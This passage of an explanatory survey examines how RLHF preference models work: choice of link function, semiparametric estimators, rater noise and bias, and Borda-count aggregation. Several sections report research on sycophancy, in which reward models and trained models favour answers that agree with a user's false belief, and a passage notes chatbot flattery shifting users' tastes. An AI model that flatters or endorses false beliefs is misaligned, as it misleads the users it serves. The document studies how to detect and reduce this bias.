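| Link function | Gap at 73% | Gap at 99% | Large gap ÷ small gap |
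|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (probability = 0.5 + gap) | 0.23 | 0.49 | 2.1 |
| Probit (noise difference with variance 1) | 0.61 | 2.33 | 3.8 |
| Logit | 0.99 | 4.60 | 4.6 |
| Cauchy (noise difference with many extreme values) | 0.88 | 31.8 | 36 |

The units of the gaps are arbitrary, but the ratio between the gaps affects which changes training favours. Across five equally common prompts, a change to a language model might bring a gain of the larger size on one and a loss of the smaller size on each of the other four. From the same rater choices, the logit gives a gain of 4.60 and total losses of 3.98, so training would favour the change. The probit gives a gain of 2.33 and total losses of 2.45, so training would discourage it.

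The logit and the probit differ mainly on lopsided comparisons. For choice probabilities from 50% to 73%, the logit implies a utility gap about 1.6 times the probit's, so rescaling the utilities makes the two models nearly match. At 99%, the logit's gap is nearly twice the probit's. If most comparisons are close, it hardly matters which model a developer uses.

Comparisons can in principle show whether the logit or the probit curve is right, because the utility gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, the logit predicts that A beats C 98.8% of the time, and the probit predicts 99.5%. But we would need roughly a thousand judgements of A against C to tell these predictions apart.

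Algorithms can perform worse when they assume a badly wrong link function. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) reports an experiment in which simulated raters followed a linear link while the training algorithms assumed a logistic one. Most of the algorithms did significantly worse than when the assumption was correct.

The paper's new method was an exception. It builds on an earlier algorithm by Zhang and Ying, in which raters compare an agent's behaviour with and without a small random change. The earlier algorithm uses the link function to convert the raters' votes into a difference in value, which determines how far to move the agent. The new method uses only which version won and moves the agent by a step of a chosen size, so it needs no link function. Under the wrong link, the earlier algorithm still moved the agent in the right direction, but its steps were the wrong length. Both methods need new comparisons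 throughout training, which would be expensive with human raters.

### Learning without choosing a link

Kallus proposes a way to train on existing comparisons without choosing a link. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, starts from the same formula as DPO. He sets a limit on the KL divergence instead of a penalty, but the best model π* has the same form, for whichever value of τ makes it meet the limit. The difference in reward between two answers is then

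r(y₁) − r(y₂) = τ·t

where t = ln(π*(y₁)/π₀(y₁)) − ln(π*(y₂)/π₀(y₂)).

DPO assumes that raters choose y₁ with probability σ(τ·t). Kallus assumes only that the probability rises with the difference in reward, along some unknown curve. Since that difference is τ times t, the probability also rises with t:

P(y₁ over y₂) = Ψ(t)

The curve Ψ absorbs both the link function and τ. Econometricians call this a *single-index model* because the prompt and the two answers affect the choice only through one number, t. Each candidate language model implies a value of t for each comparison. Training searches for the language model whose values of t best predict the choices, whatever the shape of the curve. The approach is *semiparametric*, meaning that part of the model, here the curve, has no fixed formula.

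This requires *policy realizability*, which means that training must be able to reach the best model. Otherwise, the methods Kallus proposes may each produce a different approximation, and his guarantees do not apply.

#### Why an unknown curve does not hide the answer

An unknown curve seems to leave too much freedom, because we could replace every t with its cube and change Ψ to match. The order would stay the same, and so would every prediction.

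The cubed values fail because the value of t for A against C must equal the value for A against B plus the value for B against C. Cubing true values of 2, 1 and 1 gives 8, 1 and 1, and no language model implies those numbers. Kallus proves that the only changes to t that preserve all the predictions are changes of unit, provided that each prompt has at least three possible answers and the comparisons cover a rich enough range of gaps. The limit on the KL divergence then determines the unit.

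His identification condition is that any language model that predicts the choices as well as the best one must imply the same rewards, apart from the unit and a constant for each prompt. The condition can fail when a prompt has only two possible answers, because there is nothing to add up.

#### Three estimators

For each candidate language model, the *profiled* estimator sorts the comparisons by t and finds the non-decreasing curve that makes the recorded choices most probable. For example, if four equal groups of comparisons, ordered by t, have win rates of 30%, 60%, 50% and 90%, the estimator merges the middle two at 55%. Kallus proves that this estimator approaches the best model as the data grow, but he gives no rate of convergence. It can also be hard to train, because small changes to the language model can cause abrupt changes in the fitted curve.

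The *orthogonalised* estimator uses a smooth average instead. It estimates the probability at t = 1 by calculating how often the first answer won in comparisons where t is close to 1. Errors in the estimated probability curve have a second-order effect on the language model, so halving them reduces their effect to about a quarter.

The orthogonalised estimator cannot distinguish t from −t, because a falling curve fits −t as well as a rising curve fits t. Without a correction, the resulting language model could favour the worst answers. Kallus adds a final step that checks whether answers with a higher t win more often, and reverses the sign if they do not.

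The *ranking* estimator needs no curve. Let s be the amount by which a language model favours the answer that won a comparison, which is negative if it favours the loser. The estimator takes two comparisons at a time and counts them as correctly ordered if s₁ + s₂ is positive. A pair with s₁ = −1 and s₂ = 2 therefore counts as correctly ordered, because the model favours the winner in the second comparison by more than it favours the loser in the first. This makes the estimator sensitive to the size of s, whereas counting correct predictions would use only its sign.

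Algorithms cannot easily optimise a yes-or-no condition, so in practice Kallus uses a smooth version:

loss = −ln σ(s₁ + s₂)

This is similar to the DPO loss, but applied to pairs of comparisons. It brings back the logistic function, which makes it somewhat sensitive to the true link. The ranking estimator's theoretical guarantees can also be much weaker than the orthogonalised estimator's. In one case in Kallus's analysis, halving the guaranteed error takes about 16 times as many comparisons with the orthogonalised estimator and about 4,000 times as many with the ranking one.

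#### Tests with simulated raters

Kallus tested the three estimators on simulated raters whose link function was the average of two logistic curves, one shifted left and the other right. With no shift, this is an ordinary logistic curve. With the largest shift, raters choose the better answer 51% of the time at a gap of 0.5, 56% at a gap of 1 and 94% at a gap of 2, almost as if they could not see differences below a certain size.

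Kallus first tested the methods on an artificial problem with ten possible answers and 1,000 comparisons, repeating the test 1,000 times. All the methods did well with no shift. As the shift grew, DPO and the ranking estimator got worse, though the ranking estimator held up somewhat under small shifts. The profiled estimator did less well overall but changed little, and the orthogonalised one did best at every shift.

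The second test used Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model, and 5,000 prompts from the public UltraFeedback collection. The model wrote two answers to each prompt, a reward model scored them, and the same shifted curves turned the difference in score into a simulated choice. DPO and the new methods again performed similarly with a logistic link, and DPO lost more reward as the link moved further from logistic. This time the ranking estimator was the most stable of the three, while the other two gave noisy results.

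Kallus ran the second test only four times and advises reading it qualitatively. The tests show that a wrong link function can harm DPO, but they don't measure how far real raters depart from the logit, because a program made all the choices. His case for the new methods is mainly theoretical.

### When some choices are noisier than others

Kallus allows the noise to have any distribution, but it must be the same for every comparison, whether the prompt is a difficult legal question or a simple request for a recipe. *Dissecting the random component of utility*, a review of research on consumer choice, finds this unlikely. The evidence it covers suggests that the amount of noise varies between people, within the same person, and across times and places.

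Kallus discusses the maximum score estimator, which the economist Charles Manski introduced in 1975 and which avoids the assumption. It requires only that the better option win more than half the time, even if the curve differs for every comparison. But it learns only which option is better, and Kallus shows that this generally isn't enough to determine how much better unless the reward has a very simple form, such as a weighted sum of features.

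#### Differences between raters

Choice modellers met this problem when they compared groups of people. Suppose an analyst fits a logit to two groups of raters, and the estimated weights on courtesy and brevity are 1.0 and 0.5 for the first group and 2.0 and 1.0 for the second. The second group might care twice as much about both, or it might have the same tastes and half as much noise.

In 1993 the marketing researchers Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere proposed testing whether one group's weights are a constant multiple of the other's. Here the multiple is 2 for both attributes, so a difference in β alone can explain the different weights. If the second group's weights had been 2.0 and 0.2, no single multiple would fit, and the analyst would conclude that the groups had different tastes.

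Some researchers have argued that much of the apparent variation in taste is really variation in noise. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* tested this on ten data sets, and in all of them, models that let the amount of noise vary between people did better than an ordinary mixed logit. Taste and noise are still hard to separate for any one person, since someone with weak tastes about everything makes the same choices as someone with strong tastes and a lot of noise.

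Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, apply this idea to language models. They let β depend on a description x of the rater, such as their age or gender, while everyone shares the same reward:

P(y₁ over y₂) = σ(β(x)·(r(y₁) − r(y₂)))

Liu and colleagues fix part of β(x) in advance to set the unit of reward. Their algorithm then alternates between adjusting the reward and adjusting β. The method also gives confidence intervals for the rewards.

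The shared reward is a strong assumption. Suppose the 30 raters who chose the casual email are all under 25 and reliably prefer casual writing, while the other 70 are older and reliably prefer formal writing. With one reward for everybody, the model can fit the younger raters' choices only by giving those raters a negative β. They have different tastes, but Liu and colleagues interpret a negative β as non-expert or even adversarial behaviour.

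*PEBS* (2026) estimates separate calibration parameters for each rater. Many raters label only a few comparisons, so the method pulls each rater's estimates towards those of the group, which keeps a few unusual labels from producing an extreme estimate. Developers can also let β vary with the situation, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) lowers β for answers that may exploit a cognitive bias.

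#### Differences between questions

If β varies between questions, a developer can mistake a quality that raters find hard to judge for one they care little about. Suppose one legal answer is 3 points better than another, but the raters have no legal training and choose it only 60% of the time. A logit with β fixed at 1 gives a gap of 0.4. If the same raters choose the more cheerful of two birthday messages 73% of the time, the fitted gap is 1. Training would give up some legal accuracy for a more cheerful tone, even if the raters care far more about accuracy when they can recognise it.

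More labels from the same raters would not solve this, because a small gap and a low β produce the same 60%. The developer could ask lawyers to judge the same pair. If the lawyers choose the better answer 95% of the time, the gap is probably not small, provided they want the same things from a legal answer as the other raters do.

#### Differences between types of feedback

The amount of noise can also depend on the kind of feedback people are asked to give. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) studied a simulated robot that moves around a grid of coloured squares and must learn which colours a person values. The person can demonstrate a good route, compare two routes, or stop the robot partway along its route.

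Earlier methods often set β to 1 for every type of feedback, but Ghosal and colleagues estimated it separately for each type. In a calibration stage, they specified which colours were valuable, collected feedback based on those values, and calculated the β that made this feedback most probable. They then used that β to learn an unknown reward. When the simulated people were very noisy, this worked much better than setting β to 1 and nearly as well as using the true β.

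Setting β too high did more harm than setting it too low. Suppose a person chooses a route that is 2 points worse than the alternative under the true reward. The model gives this choice a probability of 45% when β is 0.1, 12% when β is 1, and less than 0.01% when β is 5. At β = 5, a single such mistake would almost rule out the true reward. If the person never makes mistakes, the true reward remains among the best explanations of their choices at any β.

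This problem is less serious for a reward model trained only on comparisons. If β is too high for all of them, the network can compensate by making every gap smaller. The robot could not do this so easily, because it had to choose from 1,000 candidate rewards. But when developers combine several types of feedback with different amounts of noise, a single change of scale cannot correct them all.

A fitted β also helps to decide which type of feedback to request. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations, which are choices among all possible routes, revealed the most only when people were fairly consistent. When β was low, comparisons were more informative, because the robot could pick two routes that differed in a useful way, while a noisy demonstration might reveal little.

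They also tested the method on seven people, using controls designed to make demonstrations difficult. Fitting β improved what the robot learned from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the robot chose which type of feedback to request. The sample is very small, but the results agree with the simulations.

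Calibration is easy when a researcher can tell someone to value blue squares and avoid red ones, but a rater can't as easily be told exactly how much to value courtesy in an email. Developers could instead use questions with known answers, such as which of two summaries contains more factual errors, but a rater's β on those questions may differ from their β when they judge tone.

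## What if people err systematically?

The rationality coefficient β can describe people who make few mistakes or many, but not people who consistently err in one direction. Suppose a user asks a language model why the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. One answer says that it isn't visible, and the other accepts the false premise. The raters value the correction 1 point more, so under the logit with β = 1 they choose it 73% of the time.

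If 40% of the raters click at random, the correction still wins 64% of comparisons. The fitted gap shrinks from 1 point to 0.57, but more labels make the correction's lead more certain. Suppose instead that all the raters read carefully but favor agreement, which adds 1.5 points to the answer that agrees with the user. That answer then wins 62% of the time, and the reward model scores it 0.5 points higher than the correction. More labels from the same raters would make this estimate more precise, but the agreeing answer would still rank first.

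The comparisons would not reveal this bias, because raters who truly valued agreement 0.5 points more than accuracy would make exactly the same choices. The reward model therefore fits the bias as utility, and it would do the same with a bias toward long or confident answers.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped labels in a public set of comparisons to measure how much random error a reward model can tolerate. Swapping 10% of the labels reduced the model's accuracy at predicting choices by only 0.9 percentage points. The average reward gap shrank faster, halving once 16% of labels were swapped in a small model and 33% in a larger one. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the reward signal, while swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact.

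### A measured case: agreeing with the user

*Sycophancy* is the tendency to endorse a user's belief even when it is wrong. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when the fitted reward favours it. For a prompt that contains a false belief, they compare each answer that endorses the belief with each answer that corrects it, use the link function to convert each pair's win rate into a reward gap, and average the gaps. If raters choose as the random utility model assumes, the fitted reward favours agreement exactly when the average gap favours agreement.

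An agreeing answer can win most comparisons and still score lower than the corrections on average. Suppose it beats each of nine corrections 60% of the time but loses to a tenth, excellent correction 99% of the time. It wins 54% of comparisons overall. It scores 0.41 points above each of the nine corrections and 4.6 points below the tenth, so the corrections score 0.09 points higher on average.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement with a user's wrong guess. They added a wrong guess to factual questions, generated 64 answers per question that endorsed the guess and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Selecting the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts.

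These measurements come from reward models, not raters, so the fitting could have introduced the bias. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares reward models with people. The models favoured agreeable answers about as much as people did, but favoured jargon and vague statements much more. The preference for agreement therefore probably comes from the raters, while at least part of the preference for jargon does not.

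Training then enlarges the bias. If the starting model agrees with the user 20% of the time and agreeing answers score 0.5 points higher, the optimal model agrees 40% of the time with the KL weight τ at 0.5, and 97% of the time with τ at 0.1. Shapira and colleagues propose penalizing answers that endorse a false belief by just enough (0.5 points in this example) to stop agreement from becoming more common. They prove that this is the smallest departure from ordinary RLHF that prevents the increase, but they did not train a model with it. The method also requires a reliable detector of agreement, and users often only hint at what they believe. Removing a single bias may not be enough, because *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) finds that reward models typically rely on several correlated features, so correcting for one can shift training pressure to another.

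### Assuming the wrong kind of mistake

If a developer knew that agreement added 1.5 points, they could subtract those points from the fitted reward and recover the correction's true 1-point lead. A known bias therefore does little harm, and Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) showed in *Human irrationality* that it can even help in inferring the reward.

Chan and colleagues simulated people, because a real person's true reward is unknown, which makes it impossible to tell how wrong an inference is. They altered one part of a rational agent's planning at a time, producing agents that planned only a few steps ahead, overestimated their control over chance, or weighted losses more than gains. A program then used up to 30 steps of each agent's behavior in small random environments to calculate the probability of each of 64 possible rewards.

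When the program knew an agent's bias, it often inferred the reward better than it did from a rational agent. Of the eight kinds of irrationality, only the unequal treatment of gains and losses never helped. A driving simulation shows why irrationality can help. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in the same way under all four candidate rewards, so watching the driver revealed almost nothing. A driver who planned three steps ahead left the road to overtake if speed mattered enough to them, and merged otherwise. Watching this driver was about as informative as ruling out two of the four candidates.

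The results reversed when the program wrongly assumed that the agents were Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they followed the logit. Its inferences were sometimes worse than its initial guess, made before it saw any behaviour. For example, an agent who can see only four steps ahead walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one is out of sight. The program infers that the agent values the two rewards about equally, and becomes more confident of this with every repetition. Whether the program assumed the right model affected its inferences much more than which bias the agent had. Knowing the kind of bias but not its strength was often enough to do better than the logit.

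These agents made long sequences of decisions, whereas a rater who compares two emails makes one. The size of the effects is therefore weak evidence of how large they would be for language models.

### How wrong can the model be?

Nobody will ever have an exact model of people, so it matters how quickly the inferred reward becomes less accurate as the model does. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one alarming result and one reassuring one.

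When actions lie on a continuous scale, such as the angle of a steering wheel, a tiny error in the assumed model of a person can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. For any record of behaviour and any assumed model, Hong and colleagues construct a person who differs from the model by as little as we like in every situation, and for whom each recorded action was the most likely one. Yet the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest that any two candidate rewards could produce. The construction changes the person's probabilities only at the exact actions in the record. These narrow spikes barely affect the overall difference between person and model, but they determine which reward fits the record best. Real people are unlikely to deviate in such a contrived way.

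The reassuring result requires *strong log-concavity*. If we plot the logarithm of an action's probability against the reward parameters, the curve must bend downwards everywhere, by at least some amount c. Roughly, an action that becomes less likely as a parameter rises must not become more likely again as it rises further. If both the person and the assumed model meet this condition, and the data would single out one reward under a correct model, then

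expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence between person and model

Halving the divergence halves the bound, so better models of people guarantee better rewards.

The guarantee depends heavily on c and is weakest for lopsided comparisons. For the logit with two options, the bend at a choice probability of p is p(1 − p). If reward gaps never exceed 1 point, c is about 0.2 and the multiplier 2/c is about 10. If some gaps reach 4.6 points, at which the better answer wins 99% of the time, c falls to about 0.01 and the multiplier rises to about 200.

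Hong and colleagues found the predicted pattern with simulated biases in grid mazes and in a game about landing a spacecraft. They also recorded ten people playing the landing game. These players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the landing pad. The closer the assumed model was to how they played, the more accurate the inferred location of the pad was.

Later work on inverse reinforcement learning has reached less optimistic conclusions. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) concludes that very mild errors in the model of behaviour can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that if the inferred reward must rank all policies correctly, the Boltzmann-rational model is robust to a wrong β but to no other misspecification.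 The earlier bound still holds, but only for people who meet its conditions, and these results make those conditions more important.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would have to know the exact value of every action. Someone who is still learning what the options are worth makes a different kind of error, so the logit should also not be treated as a model of limited ability.

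### Regret instead of summed reward

What looks like a bias may be a sign that the model is wrong about what people were judging. In their 2017 work on robots, Christiano and colleagues assumed that people choose the clip with the higher total reward. Suppose one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends before the crash, while another shows the car swerving to avoid a certain crash and scraping the wall. The first clip has the higher total because the scrape reduces the second clip's reward, but most people would surely prefer the second.

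Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge the quality of the decisions. Let V*(s) be the most reward that an agent could still collect from state s. If chance plays no part in what follows an action, the *regret* of a clip is

regret = V*(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V*(end))

It measures how much the agent lost by not acting in the best possible way. The choice probability is again logistic:

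P(clip 1 over clip 2) = σ(regret of clip 2 − regret of clip 1)

Suppose each step costs 1 point and an agent starts five steps from its goal. One clip shows the agent taking two steps towards the goal, and the other shows it taking two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the summed-reward model predicts that people choose each clip half the time. The regrets are 0 and 4, so the regret model predicts that people choose the first clip 98% of the time.

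To test the two models, Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game in which every event had a dollar value, such as a gain of $50 for reaching the destination and a loss of $50 for hitting a sheep. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Regret predicted these preferences better than summed reward, but neither model predicted them well. The average loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for summed reward, where lower is better and guessing gives 0.69. These losses are equivalent to giving each recorded choice a probability of about 57% and 54%, respectively.

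With small samples of preferences, rewards fitted under the regret model also produced near-optimal driving more often than those fitted under the summed-reward model, though both models succeeded with large samples. The researchers had collected some of the pairs specifically to help the summed-reward model, and without those pairs it did worse than driving at random.

Knox and colleagues also prove that unlimited comparisons identify the best behaviour if people choose by regret. A clip in which every action is optimal has zero regret, and any other clip has positive regret. The optimal clips are therefore exactly those that never lose more than half their comparisons. Any reward that predicts the same choices must have the same optimal clips, and so the same optimal actions. The proof holds with or without noise, but it shows only that the comparisons identify the best actions, not the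 reward of each step.

Summed reward offers no such guarantee in general. Comparisons between clips of equal length can't reveal a constant added to every step. In a game that ends at the goal, changing the reward per step from −1 to +1 leaves every choice probability the same but rewards the agent for never finishing.

The choice between the reward and regret models matters little when raters compare complete answers to a single prompt. Both answers start from the same state and end the episode, so differences in regret equal differences in reward and the two models make the same predictions. The models differ when raters judge one reply in the middle of a conversation, where a reply may be good because it sets up a better ending.

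### Beliefs, gains and losses

The regret model assumes that people know the best behaviour. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, object that we often build AI systems precisely because people don't know it. In their example, a robot in a grid has to reach a treasure. A person who wrongly believes that the left edge leads round to the other side prefers a clip in which the robot moves left. An agent that knows the true layout and assumes that the person does too concludes that something valuable is at the left edge.

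They suggest scoring a clip by its *bootstrapped return*:

score = sum of rewards in the clip + V(end)

Here V is what the person expects to follow, whether or not they are right. If we fit r and V separately, r represents the person's goals and V represents their beliefs. A learner that didn't separate them would treat capturing the queen in chess as a goal, when people like it only because they think it helps them win.

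Marklund and Van Roy prove that the fitted r reflects the person's goals if a reward function can express those goals and the person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine after it. The method also works if people choose by summed reward, because V can then be zero. Their tests used simulated choices, so how well the separation works with real raters is still unknown.

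A third account is *prospect theory*, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and feel losses more strongly. Chan and colleagues model this by replacing a gain of r with ln(1 + r) and a loss of r with −c·ln(1 + r). With c = 2, a gain of 10 feels like 2.4 and a loss of 10 feels like −4.8.

In 2024 Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues built a training method on this idea, called *Kahneman–Tversky optimization* (KTO) after the psychologists who developed the theory. KTO needs no comparisons, only labels that mark single answers as good or bad. Like DPO, it takes the implied reward of an answer from the language model itself:

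u = τ·(ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) − z)

The reference point, z, is the average of the logarithm over the model's own answers, which is the model's KL divergence from the starting model. Training maximises a sum in which each good answer contributes σ(u) and each bad answer contributes σ(−u). Developers can weight good and bad labels differently, for example to make losses count more.

KTO largely ignores labels that strongly contradict the model, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss responds strongly to them. If a rater marks an answer as good but u is −3, the gradient of KTO's loss with respect to u has size 0.05, compared with 0.25 when u is 0. In the Bradley–Terry loss, a choice that contradicts a 3-point gap produces a gradient of size 0.95. KTO's small gradients protect it from wrong labels, but they also make it slow to learn from correct labels on examples that are hard for the model. KTO assumes its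 curve describes people and does not estimate it from the raters, so good results from KTO would not establish that they judge in this way.

Developers can also try to make people's choices fit the model, instead of changing the model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that rewording the question alone can shift people's choices towards an assumed model and improve the fitted reward, although the effect varies with the task and the model. This is useful, but it also means that the answer depends partly on how the developer words the question.

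### Lowering β when a judge suspects bias

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, published by Tiffany Horter and colleagues in May 2026, keeps the logit and changes β for each label. The biases it covers include the conjunction fallacy. After reading that Linda is bright, outspoken and concerned with social justice, most people say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

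For each comparison, a language model acts as judge and estimates the probability D that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. The rationality coefficient for that label is then

β = σ(k·(θ − D))

where θ is the threshold at which β falls to 0.5 and k sets how sharply it falls. With θ at 0.5 and k at 10, a choice with a D of 0.1 gets a β of 0.98, and one with a D of 0.9 gets 0.02. Suppose three raters choose the biased answer, one chooses the correct answer, and the reward model scores both equally. With β fixed at 1, the three push with a combined force of 1.5 against 0.5. With the adjusted β, they push with 0.03 against 0.49, and the single correct label wins.

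Because D depends on the answer chosen, someone who resists the bias keeps full weight on the same question. But the formula then no longer describes how people choose, so the method is better understood as a way of weighting labels. For example, if the correct answer is 1 point ahead, the formula gives a 73% chance of choosing it and a 50% chance of choosing the biased one, which adds up to more than 100%.

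Horter and colleagues tested it on two datasets that have a reference answer for every question. BRU has 205 questions on eight biases, and CogBias has about 30,000 cases on 30 biases. They left out stereotyping, one of the CogBias biases, and turned each remaining question into a choice between the correct answer and a biased one. They used no raters and simulated the labels, with three votes for the biased answer for every vote for the correct one.

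On CogBias, the language model chose the correct answer 42.4% of the time before this training. After training on labels with different proportions of bias, the results were:

| Biased labels per correct label | Correct answers with β fixed at 1 | Correct answers with adjusted β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Other fixed values of β, and random ones, failed in the same way as β = 1. On BRU, the adjusted β gave 49.2% correct answers, while the alternatives gave 9–10%. The improvement over the untrained model was 8.3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant with only 21 test questions.

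In the first row of the table, half the labels are biased and half are correct. The labels therefore contain no information about which answer is right, so the rise to 82.7% must come from the judge. The results for individual biases support this. Correct answers rose by more than 80 percentage points on the 21 kinds of bias that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, and by at most 1 point on the four where it did little better than chance.

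### Who decides what counts as a bias?

In Linda's case, probability theory gives a correct answer. No comparable standard exists for a rater who prefers a warm email to an efficient one, or a reassuring medical answer to a blunt one. A developer who lists warmth as a bias is overruling the rater, and a judge model then does the same thousands of times without anyone checking. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, but say they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown people to be less rational. That defence covers their two datasets, but not most of what raters see. The researchers also note that language models pick up human biases in training, so a judge may share the bias it is supposed to detect.

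An alternative is to ask people what they value and treat departures from it as errors. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, tested how well stated values match ratings. They used PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people said how much they cared about qualities such as factuality and creativity and then rated 29,347 answers from 21 language models. The survey did not ask about an answer's length, its formatting or whether it was worded as a refusal. Yet these features tracked people's ratings no less closely than the researchers' text-based measures of the surveyed qualities did.

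Some of that mismatch may not be bias. People who said they cared about a quality favoured models that other people perceived as strong in it, so part of the mismatch comes from how researchers measure qualities in a text. People also differed in what they wanted. Those who asked for shorter answers in their written comments gave length less weight in their ratings than those who asked for longer ones. Favouring length is not a bias in someone who wants detail, and a uniform penalty on long answers would make the reward less accurate for them.

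### Preferences that form during the comparison

A choice is biased only if it departs from a true preference, and people may not have one. Ghafouri and colleagues review decades of evidence that people often construct preferences when asked for them. For example, people will choose A over B and then rate B higher, and they respond differently to a 90% survival rate than to a 10% death rate.

Preference data show similar instability. In the PRISM dataset, when the same person scored nearly identical exchanges, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of 683 pairs. One person scored a greeting and the model's friendly reply 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 such cases in which the exchanges were exactly the same. They judged that in 25 the text gave no basis for a preference, and that in 14 the person had constructed one from whatever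 seemed important at the time. They had selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the proportions don't apply to ratings in general.

Wu had fifty people compare pairs of AI answers and then explain their choices. On some trials the page showed them the answer they had rejected and told them they had picked it. They failed to notice 91% of the time, and many gave reasons for preferring the rejected answer. This is strong evidence against trusting people's explanations, but weaker evidence against trusting their choices, because the swap came after they had chosen and some explanations still described the answer they had actually chosen. People may also forget which of two unfamiliar texts they chose, even if they had a reason at the time.

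Defenders of the standard approach reply that a model can be useful without being literally true, as the logit was in 2017 when the simulated rater made no errors. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that the usual model is a reasonable approximation when raters understand the question in the same way, hold settled views, and use an interface that doesn't distort those views. They think many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer meet these conditions. They are more doubtful about contested judgements of harm, where the less consistent raters also gave lower ratings, so their inconsistency did not average out. A more complex noise model might capture that pattern, but the different kinds of response would still need different remedies.

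The reply works best when the developer only wants to predict which answers similar raters will pick in a similar interface, since that doesn't require raters to have settled preferences. It works less well once the system influences what people want, which is the concern of *Constructive Alignment* (2026). If a chatbot's flattery gradually makes its users like flattery more, its reward will rise and the logit may fit their choices perfectly.

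## What does a single reward mean when raters disagree?

The usual reward model has no information about the rater, so it gives each answer one score for everybody. Even if all raters have settled preferences and never make mistakes, they may want different things, and the score then has to combine their preferences by some rule. The loss function determines that rule, whether or not the developers intended it.

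Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) found in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to pooled choices ranks answers by *Borda count*, which here means the average share of comparisons an answer wins against the others. The name comes from an old voting rule in which each voter ranks the candidates and gives each one a point for every rival ranked below it.

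### Why the fitted reward follows the average win rate

The result assumes that there are unlimited comparisons, that every pair comes up equally often, and that the reward model can give each answer any score. Let p(a, c) be the share of raters who choose answer a over answer c. During fitting, the net push on a's reward from this pair is p(a, c) − σ(r(a) − r(c)), the actual win rate minus the predicted one. At the best fit, the pushes on every answer cancel, so

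sum of σ(r(a) − r(c)) over the other answers c = sum of p(a, c) over the other answers c

The model may get individual pairs wrong, but it must predict each answer's total correctly. Now add σ(0), which is 1/2, to both sides, so that the sum on the left runs over every answer, including a itself. Writing G(x) for the sum of σ(x − r(c)) over every answer c gives

G(r(a)) = 1/2 + sum of p(a, c) over the other answers c

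G is the same function for every answer and increases with x, so an answer with a higher total has a higher reward. Zermelo's chess ratings depend on win totals in the same way.

Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The average win rates are 0.6 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.2 for C, so B gets the highest reward. Yet a majority prefers A to B, and a majority prefers A to C. The best-fitting rewards are 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C, which give these predictions:

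| Comparison | Actual share of raters | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

All three predictions are wrong, but the totals match. A's two win rates, for example, add up to 1.2 in both columns.

Ranking B first is defensible, since nobody ranks it last and 40% of raters rank A last. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that Borda count satisfies *Pareto optimality*, meaning that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the group ranking places the preferred answer higher. Borda count does not guarantee *pairwise majority consistency*, which requires the group ranking to agree with the majority on every pair whenever some ranking can. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that DPO's implied reward also follows Borda count, so DPO shares these properties.

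### Removing an answer can reverse the order

Removing C leaves only two answers, so the average win rate is the majority vote and A wins with 60%. Nobody has changed their mind about A and B, but the group's order of the two has reversed. This violates Arrow's IIA, which requires that order to depend only on how people rank A against B.

Although the fitted rewards depend on C, the fitted model still satisfies Luce's IIA, because for any given rewards the odds of A against B don't depend on C.

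This can happen even if raters never see A, B and C together, as long as they have compared C with each of the other two. If developers draw both answers in every comparison independently from the same language model, then by the same proof the reward ranks answers by their average win rate against a random draw from that model. In the example, B ranks first if C makes up more than a fifth of the draws, and A ranks first if C makes up less. A developer could therefore change which answer ranks first by changing how often the model writes C, even though hardly anybody wants C.

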